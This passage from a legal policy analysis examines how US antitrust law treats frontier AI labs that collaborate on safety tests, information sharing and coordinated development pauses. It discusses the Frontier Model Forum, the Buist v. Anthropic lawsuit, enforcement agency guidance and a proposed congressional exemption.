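The provisions on joint ventures could be more useful to labs, because they do protect the companies themselves. They cover experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that they would probably cover labs that jointly design methods for attacking a model to find its flaws, or that exchange technical benchmarks. But the definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict what the parties produce or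 market outside the venture. Labs could therefore develop a safety test together under the Act, but it would not cover an agreement not to release models that fail the test. Lack of coverage would not make that agreement illegal, but the labs would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law and risk triple damages.

### A hypothetical: five labs and an open-weight rival

Suppose five labs, which together sell most of the access to advanced AI models, form an association and adopt a release test. A model fails if testers can get it to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. The five labs' models pass. A sixth company's model is open-weight, meaning that the company publishes the numbers that determine the model's behavior. It fails because anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Only the five labs could vote on the test. They have published no evidence for the pass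 mark, and each has promised the others not to release a model that fails. Cloud providers stop hosting the sixth company's model, and the company sues under Section 1.

The labs are in a weak legal position because they made the decision themselves, so they have no Noerr immunity, and because the association is too one-sided to qualify for the 2004 protections. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, because the agreement takes the form of a product standard. It could apply the per se rule instead if the labs had threatened to take their business away from cloud providers that hosted the rival. In the Indiana case, the U.S. Supreme Court said this rule is generally reserved for boycotts of this kind, in which companies with market power pressure suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor.

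The labs' position is considerably stronger if independent scientists vote and the labs only submit data and argue. The labs would then be trying to persuade the decision-makers rather than making the decision themselves, and a rival would have to show that they did something improper, such as submitting data they knew to be false. Felstead similarly suggests that an independent auditor's objective tests could help labs argue for the rule of reason. But much of the expertise on advanced models is inside the labs. If the scientists adopt a lab's draft because nobody else understands the subject, a court might treat the lab as the real decision-maker, as the trial court treated Joor's president in the fuel tank case. A mixed panel that included customers and open-weight developers would be harder for a lab to control in this way, provided that the labs could not overturn its decisions by packing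 a general meeting with their supporters.

Better evidence would also help the association. It might publish experiments in which people using the rival's model, with its safeguards removed, got much further toward a weapon than people using a search engine. If it also held every model to the same threshold, the rival would find it hard to prove that safety was a pretext. But if the association failed every model with downloadable weights, without measuring what each could do, it would be excluding a way of doing business that may undercut its members on price. A jury could easily conclude that the rule was meant to do that. An honest mistake is less legally risky, as the sucker rod case showed. Even excellent evidence of a public benefit might not be enough if the labs could not show what their customers gained.

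If compliance is voluntary, the association publishes each model's result and each lab decides for itself what to release. A lab that holds back a failed model on its own initiative has made no agreement, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in the engineers' case that a seller may independently decline to compete in some respect. The rival might still lose customers through stigma, as Carlon did, but it could keep selling to anyone who didn't mind the result. Voluntary compliance is less safe because any of the five labs can release a failed model as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. The labs could prevent that by binding themselves, but the standard would then fail Kallay's first condition. If the pass mark were so high that no new model could meet it, the standard would amount to an agreement to pause.

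If a state enacts the test, the rival can't recover for sales that the law forbids, just as Sessions couldn't. The rival could still sue over customers it lost elsewhere because of the association's own test. The labs would be safer if the government wrote the test, because standards developed by government bodies are generally not open to antitrust challenge, as Congress noted in the 2004 law. Official approval of a test the labs wrote themselves would protect them much less. The Indiana dentists claimed that their agreement served a state policy, and the U.S. Supreme Court answered that private collusion gains immunity on that ground only if the state actively supervises it. The five labs would not gain that immunity if a regulator endorsed their test but never reviewed how they applied it.

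## How exposed are the Frontier Model Forum and agreements to slow AI development?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which leading AI developers work together on safety. According to Felstead, its six members in November 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement that lets members share information voluntarily. Few details of how the sharing works are public. Felstead credits the Forum mainly with high-level principles, joint policy messages and some exchange of information, and looks to direct agreements between labs for anything binding.

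Nobody seems to have applied *Allied Tube* to the Forum by name, so the comparison is an inference. The Forum is in a weaker position than the NFPA was in one respect, because its members all develop AI models, whereas the NFPA drew its members from many interests. If the Forum's members voted on a standard, they would be deciding for themselves, as Allied did, rather than persuading an independent decision-maker. But the electrical code kept plastic conduit out of much of the country, and the Forum has no comparable power over who may sell a model. Its exposure therefore depends on which of its activities a plaintiff challenges.

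Paying for research is the safest of the Forum's activities, because a grant to an outside scientist doesn't limit what any member makes or charges. Joint messages to policymakers are also fairly safe, because Noerr immunity covers genuine lobbying even when competitors do it together.

Sharing information about threats carries somewhat more risk. If one member warns the others about a new way to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, each can repair its model sooner, and customers benefit. But a warning about an unreleased model can also show competitors what the model does and roughly when it will ship, and companies that know each other's release dates have less reason to hurry. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2015 by exempting exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*,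 sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI safety research, but would prefer that Congress say so.

The antitrust risk of common tests is harder to judge. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models. Felstead suspects that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept them from including unreleased models. An exchange like this should be low-risk, provided neither company promises to withhold anything from release because of the results. If the Forum published a pass mark and a non-member's model failed it, the non-member could lose customers through stigma, as Carlon did, even if every member remained free to ignore the mark. The Forum might then be sued too, since the Supreme Court in *Hydrolevel* held a non-profit society liable for what its members did in its name.

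The greatest exposure would come from a binding promise not to release, or not to develop, a model that fails.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. Everyone investigates the danger, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

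Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the labs commit to | Exposure under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
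| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings about any lab can require the others to pause | Lower, but still substantial |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a statute or regulation | None for obeying it |

An agreement among AI labs to pause development is risky because it looks like an output restriction, an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would. A cartel that cuts production can charge more because its product is scarcer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn output limits under the per se rule because they are so likely to harm competition.

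The labs could argue that during a pause they would still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted, whereas a steel cartel that cuts production limits how much steel customers can buy. They could also note that the Court has sometimes declined to apply the per se rule when judges have little experience with an arrangement, or when an industry can't offer its product without some agreed restraints. The second exception fits sports leagues, whose teams need common rules to play each other, but not AI labs, which can sell models without agreeing on a pause. The exception for unfamiliar arrangements is more promising, since courts have seen many production quotas but no safety pause triggered by a failed test.

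If the labs won that argument, a court would apply the rule of reason, and the engineers' case would still count against them. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable toward AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. He doesn't rely on this, and it is hard to see how he could, because the engineers also said they were protecting the public.

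The mutual auditor is meant to avoid any agreement between the labs. Suppose lab A's model fails and the auditor tells lab B to stop work on a similar model. Lab B has signed nothing with lab A, but it has accepted in advance that a competitor's failure will stop its own product, presumably because it expected lab A to accept the same terms. Felstead says this may function like a coordinated restraint, which seems right. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the labs a better defense than a private deal, but in practice they would still be making commitments to their competitors.

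Making a pause work conflicts with making it lawful. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all labs to stop certain training runs for six months, attracted tens of thousands of signatures. No lab paused, according to Felstead because none could be confident the others would follow. To give them that confidence, a pause needs firm commitments, notice of failures, compliance checks and consequences for cheating. Each of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

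A legal requirement avoids the conflict. A company that stops because a statute orders it to has not conspired with anyone, and the state can check compliance and punish violations. The labs could lobby for such a statute together. Under the first step of *Allied Tube*, they would be immune from antitrust liability for the harm that a valid law did to their customers and competitors. But they would take a serious risk if they agreed to stop while Congress was still considering the statute.

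Some commitments fall between a company's own policy and an agreement with other companies. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead argues that a decision merely to stop competing could be unilateral and lawful. But assisting presumably requires the other company's consent, and the charter says OpenAI will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". The charter doesn't define how close the project must be, so the commitment may never take effect.

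### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

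The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The proposal was an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12, urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis accepted it in public replies the same day.

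Amodei had written in his essay that the government should mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. According to Stan, Altman said this two days after the essay, and a day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had begun working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

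This evidence is uneven. A company can call a proposal a good idea without promising to carry it out, and Felstead notes that courts don't treat tacit coordination among a few large companies as a Section 1 violation. Asking for a waiver is poor evidence of guilt, because a careful company with a lawful plan might ask too. Lehane's statement seems more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between competitors, but the plaintiffs would still have to show what the contact was about. Several weeks of discussing when to train the next model would raise concerns that joint research on safeguards would not.

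The plaintiffs claim that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable than it would have been under competition. They sued six days after the essay, so progress had had little time to slow. The loss from a longer delay can be roughly estimated. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the length of software task AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, a two-month delay would make the longest tasks a subscriber's model could complete about 30 percent shorter. Converting that into dollars per subscriber would be difficult, particularly for people who mostly use the model for short tasks such as drafting emails.

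The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). No ruling in the case seems to have been reported since.

Like the conduit case, *Buist* concerns competitors who may be sincere about safety. The jury in the conduit case found that the steel companies partly believed their warnings about plastic, and Stan reports that the complaint against the labs does not allege that their concerns are fake. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also accept the boundary that *Noerr* drew, and don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or asking for an antitrust exemption. They are challenging what the companies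 allegedly agreed to do in the meantime.

The cases differ in who is harmed. Allied and its competitors kept a rival's product out of the code, and the rival sued. An agreement by four leading labs to slow down would exclude no one and would probably help a fifth lab catch up. The natural plaintiffs are customers, who would wait longer for better models. *Buist* also involves no standard for a court to weigh. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to companies that write product standards, as they did to Allied, but an agreement only about pace is closer to the output restrictions that courts condemn without considering the reasons for them.

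Allied had also conceded that it had an agreement with its competitors. The labs have not conceded this, and whether an agreement exists may well be the main dispute.

### What the enforcers have said

For most of this century, companies could learn how the government viewed such cooperation from guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. These included "safety zones", a type of safe harbor. One covered competitors whose combined market share was 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead concedes that probably neither would help the leading labs.

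The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. In early 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to write new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs. The agencies don't appear to have issued new guidance yet, and antitrust experts were still calling for it in November.

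Felstead had hoped that Ferguson's dissent signaled interest in new guidelines that would encourage safety work. But in September, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's reaction under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

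Friendlier guidance would give companies only limited protection. It indicates when the two agencies are likely to act, but *Buist* shows that four subscribers can sue without consulting either agency. State attorneys general can also sue, and a new administration can change the guidance.

### The bill in Congress

An exemption passed by Congress could bind private plaintiffs, and one bill would create a narrow exemption. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its stated purpose concerns the sharing of "frontier model risks". The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), emphasizes distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a better model's answers to copy its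 abilities. Banks's office (2026) describes a safe harbor for companies that share threat information and coordinate defensive measures in good faith against defined national security risks.

According to PolicyRisk's summary, a company would have to raise the exemption as a defense and prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction. A related amendment that Representative Bob Latta submitted in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) also requires that the company acted "exclusively" for a permitted purpose, and its exemption doesn't allow price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

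Allied's concern about safety was partly sincere, but that would not have met the strict "exclusively" requirement. Most labs would also have mixed motives, because a company that stops a foreign competitor from copying its model protects its own revenue as well as national security.

Latta's amendment protects information and assistance, and a promise not to train a model is neither. A lab might argue that the amendment still allows a pause because its list of forbidden conduct doesn't mention output restrictions, but this argument looks weak. The Senate bill refers to threats and defensive measures, neither of which describes a general slowdown well. The bill would reduce the antitrust risk of the Forum's information sharing but probably wouldn't help the defendants in *Buist*.

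Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, at least for a time.

### For and against an exemption

The case for a safe harbor holds even if the labs have done nothing illegal. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would survive a lawsuit, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and bad publicity. If they advise against a joint test that would have found a dangerous flaw, the public loses the benefit and no court considers whether the test was legal. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the proposed bill for a similar reason, to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

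Felstead would go further than the bill. He suggests that Congress amend the 1993 Act on joint ventures to permit output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, if the companies agree on them through a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. The exception would apply only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The proposal is more careful than a general waiver, but someone would have to decide whether the danger was real, and the companies would know more about the danger than the reviewer.

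In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and set out how to structure safety talks in the meantime. There is good reason for suspicion, because a slowdown saves the leading labs money on training while they keep selling their current models, and an exemption would let them decide together how long it lasts. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues more mildly that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

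The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which is roughly what Carlon said the steel industry had done. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to keep AI safe. A third feared that if safety could excuse harm to competition, people would soon invoke other social goals too. One contributor, however, thought that any explicit coordination needs an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

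Several contributors recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company how the department may respond to a specific plan. A letter would suit a joint test or an information-sharing agreement, because the labs can describe in advance what they will exchange and what they will withhold. It would suit a pause less well, because the department would have to say that it doesn't object to competitors agreeing to stop developing their products. The subscribers could also sue despite the letter.

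The experts' reluctance to involve Congress seems better founded for a slowdown than for threat sharing. Warning a competitor about an attack has little effect on customers, and the 2015 cybersecurity exemption is a working model. A slowdown directly affects what customers get, and if the danger is serious enough to justify one, Congress could order it for every developer, including those that would never have signed an agreement. But Congress may not act in time. Felstead considers a statutory pause the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.
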